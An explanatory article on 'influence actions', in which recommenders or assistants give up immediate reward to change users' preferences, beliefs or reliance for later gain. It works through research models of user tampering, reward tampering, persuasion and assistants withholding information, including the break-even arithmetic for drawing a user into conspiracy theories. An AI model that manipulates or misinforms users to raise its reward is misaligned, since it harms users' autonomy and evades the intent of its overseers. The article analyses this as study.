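# Influence actions: giving up reward now to change a user's preferences for later gain

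## What is an influence action?

An influence action is a choice by an automated system that earns less reward now than another available choice would, but changes a user so that its later choices earn more. The concept belongs to the theory of sequential decisions, which deals with systems that act repeatedly and whose actions change the situation they face next. When a system serves a user, that situation includes the user's tastes and beliefs, which can shift in response to what the system shows them. Much of the discussion concerns recommender systems, which select news stories, videos or posts for each user, and some concerns chatbots and AI assistants.

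### Sequential decisions and reward

A news recommender is a simple case. A reader opens an app, the recommender puts an article at the top, the reader clicks or scrolls past, and the cycle repeats. According to WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, such systems rely largely on predictions of what each person will click, like, share or buy, all reactions usually called "engagement". Engagement matters commercially because, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Better Feeds* (2025) points out, more clicks this week and this quarter benefit a platform that depends on advertising.

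Engineers often describe the recommender's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) set out an MDP for news and social media in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. The *state* is what the system has on record when it chooses, for example how often the reader clicked on each category of article in the last hour, six hours and day. An *action* is the article, or bundle of articles, that the system recommends. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The *reward* is a number for each step, typically based on clicks or likes; here it is 1 for a click and 0 for none. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

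The system's objective is a sum of rewards over many steps. The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward counts. Many designs also give later rewards less weight, using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so the total becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a click three steps from now counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73, of a click today. A system is *myopic* if γ = 0, because only the present click counts.

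Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), the Berkeley computer scientist's statement to a US Senate subcommittee, describes it as learning from numerical rewards for good and bad behaviour. His early example is Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which appeared on television in 1956 and had learned to beat its creator. Draughts also shows why the horizon, the number of turns over which reward is counted, matters. Giving away one piece to capture two on the next turn is a bad move if the count stops after the first turn.

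### The cost, the change and the gain

An action is an influence action if it meets three conditions. It yields less immediate reward than an available alternative. It changes the user's *cognitive state*, meaning everything in the user that affects how they judge the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. And later actions yield more reward with the changed user than they would have with the unchanged one. The later gain doesn't have to exceed the reward given up, and whether it does depends on the horizon and the discount factor.

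An influence action gives up reward relative to what another action would have earned. Showing an article that users click three times in ten is a sacrifice if they would have clicked another article five times in ten, even though the loss would not be visible in the logs.

The standard example comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob uses a recommender that can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he dislikes conspiracy theories and would want the system never to show him any, even if he later came to believe them. He therefore reacts badly to the first one, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates the same material highly and wants more. A system that maximizes the sum of his reactions over enough steps will show him the first item despite his bad reaction. It will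 then keep showing him more, because Bob drifts back to his original preferences whenever it stops.

Carroll and colleagues use the word "influence" for every conspiracy item the system shows Bob. Under the three-part definition, only the first item qualifies, because Bob already likes such items by the time he sees the second, so the system gives up no reward by showing it.

An influence action isn't bad by definition. A recommender might show a reader long investigative articles that the reader skips for a month and then comes to love, and the structure would be the same as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence in their own example can look desirable if the same mathematics is paired with a different story.

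The definition also doesn't require an intention to manipulate, or even a concept of a mind. The recommender's state may contain only click counts. During training, some policies happen to show conspiracy items early to readers with records like Bob's, and if those policies collect more clicks in total, the learning procedure shifts towards them. The procedure handles the way people change in response to recommendations like any other regularity in how states follow one another, such as people reading less at weekends. Russell applies the technical term "agent" to anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats, and in his testimony he dismisses the film-maker's worry about machines becoming conscious. He argues that the problem is competence, as it is for a chess player who loses to a better program. A platform's engineers can therefore truthfully deny having designed their system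 to change anyone, but their denial is very little evidence about what the system's policy does.

### Four things that are easily mistaken for it

We can distinguish influence actions from similar ones by asking whether picking the same item would still make sense if nothing could change the user's preferences. For an influence action it would not, because the system would still give up reward now but gain nothing later.

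A myopic system will choose clickbait because a misleading headline gets a click now, without any change in the reader's preferences. WIRED's article uses clickbait to show that a click is poor evidence that an item is good, which is a flaw in how reward is measured and is unrelated to long-term planning. The same seems true of X, formerly Twitter. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the platform's main feed treats outrage as interest and fills with content that provokes it. People react to what angers them, and the feed can gain engagement from those reactions without changing anyone's preferences.

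An item can please the user now and also change them in ways that benefit the system later. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant whose user, Alice, has asked for help with eating healthily. The assistant's training favours soothing her worries about her health over continually encouraging better habits, because she is more satisfied when soothed. The assistant influences Alice and gains reward by doing so, but it never has to accept a worse reaction now to get a better one later, so the example lacks the first part of the definition.

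Influence actions can also be confused with influence that is only a side effect. Media often change people even when no system selected an item *because* it would change them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* traces many effects of platforms to users, creators and designers adapting to one another, and gives the example of US politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. That change is real and may be harmful, but a ranking system that optimized only for the next click could have produced it. Such a myopic system can change its users by accident, but it will never choose an item with a lower predicted chance of a click in order to change them, because its objective doesn't include later clicks.

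Exploration is harder for an outside observer to distinguish from an influence action, because it also sacrifices immediate reward. A recommender that knows little about a new reader may show an opera review in place of a safe football story to find out whether the reader likes opera. It gives up some expected clicks now and earns more later because it has learned about the reader's tastes, not because it has changed them. A system that already knew everything about Bob would have no use for exploration, but it would have the same reason as before to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. In practice, one recommendation can both explore and influence, and it may be impossible to tell from a log of clicks alone which effect made it worthwhile.

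The last related concept is reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the signal that measures its success, for instance by writing false clicks into the counter. When a recommender changes Bob's preferences, his clicks are genuine, so an audit of the counter would find nothing wrong. To distinguish this from reward tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans coined the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing a user's opinions to increase later engagement. They argue that remedies for reward tampering do not carry over to user tampering. Their term is a little wider than "influence action" because it does not require the recommender to give up reward first.

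### Advertising, cigarettes and the value of a changed customer

Long before anyone built a recommender, economists had applied the same logic to advertising. In 1962 Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow proposed treating it as an investment. *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand* (Grabowski, 1977) sets out their model, in which advertising builds up a stock of "goodwill" towards the firm's product, and this stock drives demand. The stock decays at a constant rate λ, so it grows at a rate of A − λG, where A is current advertising and G is current goodwill. The firm chooses its advertising to maximise total discounted profit. An advertisement that loses money this month can therefore be worth buying, and the more heavily a firm discounts the future, the less it should spend on advertising relative to sales.

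Grabowski applied the model to data from five American industries in the 1960s. He found that advertising had a significant effect on current and later market shares for cigarettes, soft drinks, cereals and beer, but not for gasoline. The later gain therefore has empirical support, at least for brands. But *Optimum Advertising and Goodwill under Uncertainty*, which adds chance and forgetting to the goodwill model, calls advertising a "risky investment" that exchanges certain spending for uncertain profit.

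Goodwill is a vague quantity. It might rise because customers like a firm's product better or merely because they remember its name. A second line of work describes more specifically what changes in the consumer. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, suppose that a person's enjoyment of a good depends on a stock of past consumption, which grows with each use and decays over time. A person is potentially addicted when consuming more now leads them to consume more later. This resembles Bob's case only in part, because the consumer in the model foresees the habit and chooses it, and no second party gains from the change. The consumer's underlying preferences also stay fixed while the stock changes.

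The second party arrives in Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, which asks how a monopolist should price an addictive good over two periods. Selling one more pack today brings in today's revenue and also raises tomorrow's demand. The best plan therefore sets

marginal revenue today = c₁ − (p₂ − c₂) × (extra packs sold tomorrow per extra pack sold today),

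where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a pack in the two periods and p₂ is tomorrow's price. If the good is not habit-forming, the last factor is zero and the firm follows the textbook rule that marginal revenue equals cost. If it is habit-forming and tomorrow's sales are profitable, the firm should sell more cheaply today than the textbook rule allows, and with a strong enough habit it should sell below cost. Becker and colleagues suggest that this can explain why cigarette companies once gave away cigarettes on college campuses. All three parts of an influence action are present: free packs now, a new smoker, full price afterwards.

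Becker and colleagues use the campus case as an illustration and don't test it. Their better evidence comes from the opposite situation, in which a firm expects future sales to be less profitable. Creating new addicts is then worth less, so the firm should raise today's price, provided demand is sufficiently sensitive to price. Cigarette prices did rise in 1982, ahead of a widely expected federal tax increase in 1983. Becker and colleagues concede that the companies may instead have used the coming tax as a signal to raise prices together.

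How far ahead smokers look is disputed. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found the earlier evidence for Becker and Murphy's theory "very fragile", though its own test also found that smokers responded in advance to tax increases that legislatures had passed but not yet put into effect. The dispute matters less for the seller's incentive, because the pricing rule only requires that today's sales raise tomorrow's, which can happen even if smokers never think about the future.

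### Russell's argument about predictable users

In these models, a firm's managers do the calculating. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers on keeping AI under human control, Russell describes an algorithm doing it instead. Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms That Change Us* reproduces the passage. Russell writes that social media algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", but they directly influence billions of people. Designers typically set them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item the system presents. Russell argues that changing users' preferences to make them more predictable achieves this better than showing them what they like, because a predictable user is easier to supply with items they will click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and concludes that the algorithm learns to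 modify the user's mind to maximise its own reward.

In Bob's story, the gain comes from the user growing to like the material more. A recommender can also gain when a user becomes more predictable. Suppose a reader wants politics on half of all mornings and sport on the other half, and the recommender has no data that would help it predict which. If it can show only one article each morning, it gets a click half the time. If the reader came to want politics every morning, it would get a click every time, even though the reader would enjoy each article no more than before.

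Two steps in the argument need more support than the passage gives them. First, a system that maximises only the chance of a click on the present item gains nothing by changing what the reader will prefer later. The argument needs an objective that spans many steps, and Russell supplies one in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where the algorithms learn to manipulate people "in pursuit of their long-term objective". Second, Russell's claim about consequences is stronger in the book than in the essay. In the book he blames the algorithms for, among other things, the resurgence of fascism, while in the essay he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation.

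The other step is from the claim that influencing users would increase reward to the claim that systems actually do it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing ...*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that the systems of the day did. The post argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would probably be lost in noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already want. It also objects that an algorithm can increase its future clicks merely by informing someone, as when it introduces a viewer to a YouTube channel whose later videos they then watch. On the post's view, this would not count as changing what the viewer wants. Under the broader notion of a cognitive state, it does change the viewer, because beliefs are part of that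 state. If the system gave up a more likely click to make the first recommendation, that recommendation was also an influence action, even if the viewer was glad to find the channel.

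## How do decision models represent a user who can be changed?

An ordinary MDP has a fixed reward function. That works for draughts, where what counts as winning never changes, but not for Bob, who hates the first conspiracy theory he sees and enjoys the tenth. A model of Bob has to let his judgement change over time and include how the system's actions affect it.

### A reward function for each cognitive state

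Carroll and colleagues built such a model, the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of states the outside world can be in, A is the set of actions the system can take, and Θ (theta) is the set of cognitive states the user can be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the value a user in θ would place on the system taking action a in state s and the world ending up in s′.

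The remaining part is the transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). It gives the probability that the world moves to s′ and the user moves to θ′, given their previous states and the system's action. It covers the two together because each can affect the other. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant can motivate him to become one. If it does, his occupation changes, and his attitude changes too because he hates the life of a poet. A model with unrelated rules for his occupation and his attitude couldn't represent how becoming a poet changes his attitude.

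Bob's case is simpler. The world has only one state, so nothing changes except Bob, who is either "natural" or "influenced". Showing him a conspiracy theory makes him influenced, and doing nothing makes him natural again. His two reward functions are:

| Who judges | Do nothing | Show a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies at every step, including steps when Bob is in the other state. Natural Bob's −100 therefore also covers his wish to see no conspiracy theories even after he has come to believe them. A log of his reactions would never contain that wish, but people do hold such opinions. For example, someone can object strongly now to a future in which a system manipulates them and they are happy about it.

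The best policy by natural Bob's preferences is never to show conspiracy theories, while the best by influenced Bob's is always to show them, even at the start, so no policy is best by both. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal for every cognitive state the user could reach.

The numbers in the table come from each person's reward function, which Carroll and colleagues define informally as whatever the best available technique for learning rewards would produce if applied to that person in that cognitive state. These techniques infer values from choices and ratings, so they also pick up hunger, cognitive biases and false beliefs. This is why Carroll and colleagues refer to cognitive states rather than just preferences. A person's "reward function" can therefore change even when their preferences, in the ordinary sense, have not.

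### Whose judgement counts

One could argue that Bob can be represented without a new kind of model. An MDP's state can contain anything, so it could include Bob's cognitive state θ, with a single reward function for the combined state (s, θ).

When the system first shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he changes from natural to influenced. Natural Bob values this event at −100, and influenced Bob values it at 100. The combined state records both versions of Bob but doesn't determine which value to use. If the engineer uses the preferences Bob has when the system acts, the objective is *real-time reward*, which judges each step by the user's preferences at that step. This choice is familiar because clicks also reflect the user's preferences at the time, but Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven others. If the engineer makes no choice, the combined model has no definite reward function, so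 the optimal policy is undefined.

Once someone has chosen, the DR-MDP is no longer needed. Let ξ be a complete trajectory, meaning the record of every world state, cognitive state and action from start to finish, and let U(ξ) be any rule that gives each trajectory a score. Carroll and colleagues prove that for every DR-MDP and every such U, there is an ordinary MDP in which exactly the same policies are optimal. The construction is short:

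1. Make the MDP's state at each step the whole history so far.
2. Set the reward to zero at every step except the last.
3. At the last step, pay out U(ξ) for the completed history.

Every trajectory then has the same total reward in both models, so the same policies are optimal. Suppose the system shows Bob three conspiracy theories and stops. Under real-time reward, the MDP gives a reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 at the end. If natural Bob judges all three, the reward is −300. Both are valid MDPs, but they lead to opposite policies.

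The theorem concerns what an MDP can represent and doesn't guarantee that the resulting MDP can be solved in practice. Two actions over thirty steps already produce more than a billion histories. Some objectives need much less than the full history. For real-time reward, adding the user's current cognitive state to the state is enough.

The difficulty is therefore choosing U, and Carroll and colleagues argue that this can't be done on mathematical grounds. In their example, an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized she wants them both then and on later occasions when she will be tired. Her reward table has the same numbers as Bob's and her cognitive state changes in the same way, so any general rule based only on this structure must treat the two alike.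 If the AI nudges Diana under such a rule, it must also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A person who would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone is relying on something that isn't in the model. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but they doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant in the form of rewards.

### Hidden opinions in a causal diagram

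Kasirzadeh and Evans model the same kind of user from the platform's side, using a *causal influence diagram*. This is a graph in which arrows show what affects what, with separate kinds of node for decisions, rewards and everything else.

Their first diagram contains only what the platform records: the state, the recommendation, the next state and the reward. They use a thought experiment to show that this is incomplete. Two students have just joined a platform, and each has clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because friends appear in the cover photos. The platform has identical records of the two, but if it next recommends an article on federal politics, the first student is more likely to click.

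Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for the user's opinions and interests. It has an arrow coming in from earlier recommendations, since what people read can change what interests them, and an arrow going out to the next state, since their interests affect what they click. This creates a path:

recommendation → later opinions → later click record → later reward

Suppose the platform recommends an article about a political scandal, and the reader comes away angrier at one party. The platform then recommends a partisan article, which the reader is now more likely to click. The platform records the click but not the anger, and the system computes its reward by comparing the new record with the old one.

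In this diagram the reward function never changes, so a click is worth the same whoever makes it and whatever they believe. The user's opinions affect the transitions, meaning the probability that the next state contains a click. In a DR-MDP, the cognitive state selects the reward function. The two descriptions are compatible if we take real-time reward as the objective and let clicks stand in for Bob's judgement. Unlike a DR-MDP, the diagram doesn't represent what natural Bob thinks of influenced Bob's clicks. But Carroll and colleagues' analysis assumes that the user's reward functions, and how they change, are already known, which the diagram doesn't require.

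Several remedies for reward tampering require a condition that a recommender can't meet. In the kind of reward tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans compare with the problem they study, the system's actions can't alter the intended reward parameters. The system earns reward according to its estimate of those parameters, so it can gain by corrupting the estimate. The remedies remove that gain, but they require "uninformativity", which means that the true parameters have no direct effect on the next state. A recommender's state includes recent clicks, which depend on the user's interests. If designers removed all such information, the system couldn't learn which recommendations work, which was the reason for using reinforcement learning. The intended parameters also aren't fixed, because they depend on the user's interests, which the recommendations can change.

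One remedy that doesn't need uninformativity is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this is more promising, but they point out that if a reader became interested in politics on their own, the system would keep making recommendations suited to their old interests.

They also distinguish between whether user tampering is possible and whether it occurs. User tampering is *learnable* if the system can increase its expected reward by affecting the user's hidden opinions. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect later preferences. They apply this distinction to a simulated recommender.

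The test for exploitation compares two training runs, one of them in a hypothetical world where articles don't change readers. Researchers can simulate that world, but a platform can't stop articles from affecting its actual readers. The test also covers more than manipulation. For example, a recommender that learned to avoid misleading headlines because they put readers off would count as exploiting user tampering, since it would have had no such reason if headlines didn't change readers.

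### Influence compared with doing nothing

People can change even if no recommender influences them. A friend might have drawn Bob into conspiracy theories, so a difference between Bob in January and Bob in June doesn't show that the system influenced him. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare what happens under the system's policy with what would have happened under a *do-nothing policy*, which never intervenes. A policy influences the user if it produces a different probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …) than the do-nothing policy does.

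By this definition, a system can influence someone who stays the same. If a teenager would have lost interest in prank videos but a recommender sustains that interest, the recommender has influenced the teenager. A system doesn't influence a reader who would have changed in the same way without it, even if the change is large.

The do-nothing policy is hard to specify for a recommender, which has to show people something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the baseline, reasoning that a recommender based on upvotes would probably show it by default, but they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A platform could use last year's algorithm as its baseline and report that the new one influences nobody if it changes people exactly as much as the old one did. The definition is precise once a baseline is chosen, but it doesn't determine which baseline is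 fair.

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy influences the user. This test is demanding, because if two policies are both optimal and one leaves Bob alone, the objective creates no influence incentive, although a system trained on it might still learn the one that influences him. The test is also very broad, because it applies regardless of why the optimal policies change the user. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards a system only for behaving as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happens to change users, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the change contributes nothing to the system's reward.

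*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a narrower concept, the *instrumental control incentive*, which excludes side effects of that kind because it requires a decision to affect the reward *through* a particular variable. Suppose a recommender must choose between political and apolitical posts for a new user. Political posts would earn 6 clicks and apolitical ones 5, so the best policy is to show political posts. Suppose also that the recommender would get only 4 clicks if the user saw the political posts but had the opinions they would have had after apolitical ones. The other 2 clicks depend on how the political posts changed the user's opinions, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinions. In general, there is such an incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, making X alone respond as though the system had made some other decision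 would change the expected reward.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the reward. We can check for such a path without knowing any of the numbers, but finding one shows only that *some* set of numbers would produce the incentive. Everitt and colleagues also note that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. The path through the user's opinions in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram therefore doesn't show whether the incentive is strong, weak or absent on a real platform.

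The same path also matters to whether a system changes someone *intentionally*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention for artificial agents and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. If users' opinions change but no such path runs through them, the change is unintentional under this definition.

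Carroll and colleagues describe their definition of an influence incentive as broader than that of an instrumental control incentive, and it is broader in that it includes changes to the user that are side effects of the optimal policy. But it also excludes some cases that the narrower definition includes. For example, a system's optimal policy may be to leave a reader alone because any intervention would make them less interested in the app. This system has an instrumental control incentive, since the reader's cognitive state affects reward and a different decision would have changed that state. Because the optimal policy is to do nothing, however, there is no influence incentive.

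An influence action must change the user, and the system must gain through that change. To protect users, it is safer to check for any influence on them, whether or not the system gains, since a person whose outlook has shifted is no better off because the system got nothing from it. Carroll and colleagues include side effects for a similar reason. Earlier work tended to assume that accidental influence is less harmful than influence that benefits the system, but they don't think this is true in many real settings.

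### Changing what people believe

All these models could apply to a user whose preferences never change, because changing someone's beliefs can be enough to change what they do. Economists call one form of this *Bayesian persuasion*. A well-informed party commits to a rule for revealing information, and a less informed party, knowing the rule, updates their beliefs by Bayes' theorem and acts on them. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) puts this into an MDP. In its example, the informed party is a navigation app that knows the traffic and can influence the trip only by choosing what to tell the driver. The driver's reward function stays fixed.

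In the worked example, a user can take a safe option, worth 0.1 to the user and nothing to the app, or guess between two other options. A correct guess is worth 1 to both the user and the app, and a wrong one is worth -1 to the user and nothing to the app. After guessing, the user can either return to the start, worth nothing to either, or go on to a final stage, worth 0.1 to the user and 10 to the app. Rewards at each step count for half as much as those at the step before.

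Without advice, the user takes the safe option, since a blind guess is worth zero on average. If the app truthfully reveals the right answer, a myopic user guesses correctly and then goes on, and the app earns 1 + ½ × 10 = 6. A far-sighted user instead goes back to the start to collect more good advice, and the app earns only 4/3. The app can do better with this user by giving the right answer a tenth of the time and a random one otherwise. Its expected reward from the first guess falls from 1 to 0.55, but the user no longer has a reason to go back, so the app's total rises to 5.55.

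The app has given up reward now for more later, but this isn't quite an influence action, because the user knows the app's rule from the start and the vague advice doesn't change their preferences. Still, the same trade-off can arise with information alone. Gan and colleagues also show that the app can compute its best strategy efficiently against a myopic user, but even a good approximation is intractable in general against a far-sighted one.

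In that example the app and the user want different things. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an AI assistant would ever withhold information from a person whose goals it fully shares. The person's preferences are fixed and only the person knows them, so the assistant can't gain by changing them. An action interferes with the person's observations if it gives them a less informative signal than some other action with the same effect on the world and on immediate reward. They find three reasons for an ideal assistant to do this:

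- **To pass on what it knows.** A user asks for a list of available versions of a software package. The assistant can see which versions would work on the user's machine but can't send messages, so it hides the ones that wouldn't.
- **To find out what the user wants.** A user has to choose between two similar computers, and the choice would reveal little. The assistant makes one of them look like a different type, to learn which type the user prefers.
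- **To prevent mistakes.** A user must pick one of two settings. A short summary says which is better, and the full manual also says by how much.

The third reason depends on a model in which people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The user always sees an expected difference of 4 with the summary, but with the manual sees a difference of 1 half of the time and 7 the other half. For one standard setting of the error rate, the average result is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The summary's advantage is small, but it makes withholding the manual optimal.

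Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception because a user who knows the assistant's policy still has well-calibrated beliefs. Someone who knows that the assistant hides incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one, because everything on the short list will work. This defence requires the user to know the policy. With the disguised computer, for example, a user who took the screen at face value would be wrong about what they were choosing.

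A system can also change how much people *rely* on it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk. The variable ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes according to

ε (next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. If ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, reliance rises to 0.27 after one message. Oberman's example is a driver who starts by checking an app's directions and a year later can't find the way without them. The driver's goals are the same as before. A message can build reliance even when it recommends what the person was going to do anyway, so a check on whether each piece of advice changes behaviour would miss it. Oberman leaves changes in what the person wants to future work.

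### When a changed belief is a changed preference

Researchers differ in how they separate beliefs from preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open in their formalism, so whatever the reward-learning technique fails to separate from preferences ends up in the reward function. They find this odd in some cases, such as when a person doesn't want breakfast because they have just eaten it, or wants something different from an AI system only because they have learned a new fact. In neither case has the person obviously acquired a new preference.

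Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend the DR-MDP by adding a separate variable for beliefs. A single transition updates the world state, preferences and beliefs together, and it depends on the system's action and on how designers have arranged the interaction, such as how an app frames its options. They object that Carroll and colleagues ignore the layers within a person's preferences, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and values. The DR-MDP represents Diana as either tired or energized at a given moment, while a layered model lets her want to stay on the couch and also want to be someone who exercises. Kanwal and Tran recognise that layers don't settle which want should prevail. Their model is a sketch, in which the system can only infer preferences and beliefs from behaviour.

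If a model separates beliefs from preferences, it should count a change in someone's judgement as a change in preference only if correcting their beliefs would not restore the earlier judgement. Suppose Bob now rates conspiracy theories highly because he believes they are true. If good evidence convinced him that they were false and he went back to disliking them, then he wanted accurate information all along and the system changed only his beliefs. If he would still want them, because he enjoys the thrill or has made friends among other believers, his preferences have changed as well. This test may be impossible to carry out on Bob, because conspiracy theories often come with reasons to distrust anyone who disputes them.

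A recommender that earns reward from clicks has the same incentive whether it misinforms Bob or changes his preferences, because his clicks count equally in both cases. The distinction still matters when we judge the system. If Bob has only acquired a false belief, we can ask how he would rate the recommendations if he knew the truth, without choosing between natural Bob and influenced Bob. Carroll and colleagues mention an objective of this kind, under which every step would be evaluated by what the user would think with correct beliefs. Someone would still have to decide which beliefs are correct, and the objective doesn't help if Bob's preferences have changed too.

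## When does it pay to give up reward now to change the user?

Giving up reward to change a user increases total reward if the later gains, summed over all the steps the system counts, exceed the reward it gave up. Bob's two reward functions have specific numbers, so we can calculate exactly when that happens.

### Bob's break-even point

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which values each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Bob starts with his natural preferences. If the system leaves him alone, it earns 10 at every step, or 10H over H steps. If it shows him a conspiracy theory every time, it earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other H − 1, or 100H − 200 in total.

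| Steps counted (H) | Leave Bob alone | Show a conspiracy theory every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |
| 30 | 300 | 2,800 |

Influencing Bob gives the system more total reward when H is at least 3. The system loses 110 on the first item, because it gets −100 when it could have had 10. Each later step then gives it 90 more than it would have got without influencing Bob, so it takes two later steps to make up the loss.

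No mixed plan does better. If the system is going to change Bob's preferences at all, it should start at once, because it loses 90 in reward for each step it waits. If it stops after changing them, it immediately loses 200 (getting −100 instead of 100), and Bob reverts to giving only 10 a step.

With a discount factor γ and no fixed end, leaving Bob alone gives a total reward of 10/(1 − γ), and constant influence gives −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ). Influence gives more whenever γ is above 0.55. This threshold allows very heavy discounting, since at γ = 0.55 a reward five steps away counts for about a twentieth of its value. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 100 for leaving Bob alone and 800 for influence, the same as for ten undiscounted steps.

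If Bob objects more strongly, so that his reaction to the first item is −c instead of −100, influence earns 100(H − 1) − c. This is more than the system earns without influence whenever c is below 90H − 100, which is 800 over ten steps and 8,900 over a hundred. Even if c is one million, influence earns more once the horizon is longer than 11,112 steps. A long enough horizon outweighs any fixed c, because c is subtracted once and the gain is added at every later step. Discounting sets a limit, since the system then influences Bob only if c is below (100γ − 10)/(1 − γ), which is 800 at γ = 0.9 and 8,900 at γ = 0.99.

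Bob could also protest by deleting the app. The system would then lose all his future clicks, so this loss does grow with the horizon. Suppose he leaves for good after the first item with probability q, and the system earns nothing from him afterwards. Over a long horizon, influence still earns more reward on average if q is below 0.9, because influenced Bob gives ten times as much per step as natural Bob. The threshold depends almost entirely on that ratio, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration. If influenced Bob gave 12 a step instead of 100, a one-in-six chance of losing him would be enough to make influence a net loss. A platform therefore has little reason to influence users who can easily leave and would become only slightly more valuable.

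Influence may also fail. If each item changes natural Bob's preferences with probability p and otherwise leaves them as they were, the system needs 1/p attempts on average and gives up 110 in reward each time. The break-even discount factor becomes 110/(110 + 90p). It is 0.55 when influence always works, about 0.92 when p = 0.1, and about 0.99 when p = 0.01. Unreliable influence is therefore worthwhile only with a high discount factor, which engineers can change.

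Once Bob's preferences have changed, the same action gives up no reward, so even a system that counts only the present step will take it. Releasing him would now mean giving up reward that the system would never earn back, because over H steps, leaving him alone earns 10H − 110 and continuing earns 100H.

An auditor who starts in the second week will therefore find a contented user and a system that always gives him what he rates highest, with no trace of the one item he hated. An engineer who makes the system myopic in response will protect people who are still in Bob's natural state, but the myopic system will keep everyone else in the state the earlier system put them in.

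### A theorem for long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that Bob's arithmetic holds for a whole class of cases. Their Theorem 1 applies to a DR-MDP, the model in which each cognitive state has its own reward function, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and chance plays no part in the transitions.
- The user has exactly two cognitive states and starts in the first.
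- The user moves to the second only if the system takes a particular influence action, in a situation that the system can reach.
- The user can never go back.

If some policy can earn a higher long-run average of real-time reward per step after the user's preferences have changed than any policy can earn without ever influencing the user, then every optimal policy influences the user when the horizon is long enough. This holds however small the difference between the two averages is.

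The proof resembles the argument about Bob's protest. The system reaches the influence action in a fixed number of steps and can lose only a fixed amount of reward on the way. Averaged over a long enough run, that loss shrinks to zero. The total gain from changing the user grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it eventually exceeds the loss.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system leaves him alone. But calculating directly gives the same answer, with an average reward of 100 against 10. His tendency to revert makes no difference because the action that prevents it is the one he now likes best. If a user reverted quickly and disliked the actions needed to prevent it, the average after the change would have to include the lower reward from those actions.

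A "sufficiently long" horizon can be very long. If influenced Bob gave 10.1 a step instead of 100, the theorem would still favour influence, because the average would still be higher than natural Bob's 10. But at a gain of 0.1 a step, the system would need about 1,100 later steps, or three years of daily use, to recover the initial 110. The theorem shows that a break-even point exists, but not that a real platform's horizon is long enough to reach it.

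The positive margin in average reward matters too. Carroll and colleagues construct a user who, if left alone, gives almost no reward at the first step and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. If influenced, the user gives 1 at every step. Both averages equal 1, so there is no margin, and influence is optimal for every odd horizon but suboptimal for every even one. Carroll and colleagues don't expect to meet such a case in practice.

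### What a longer horizon adds and removes

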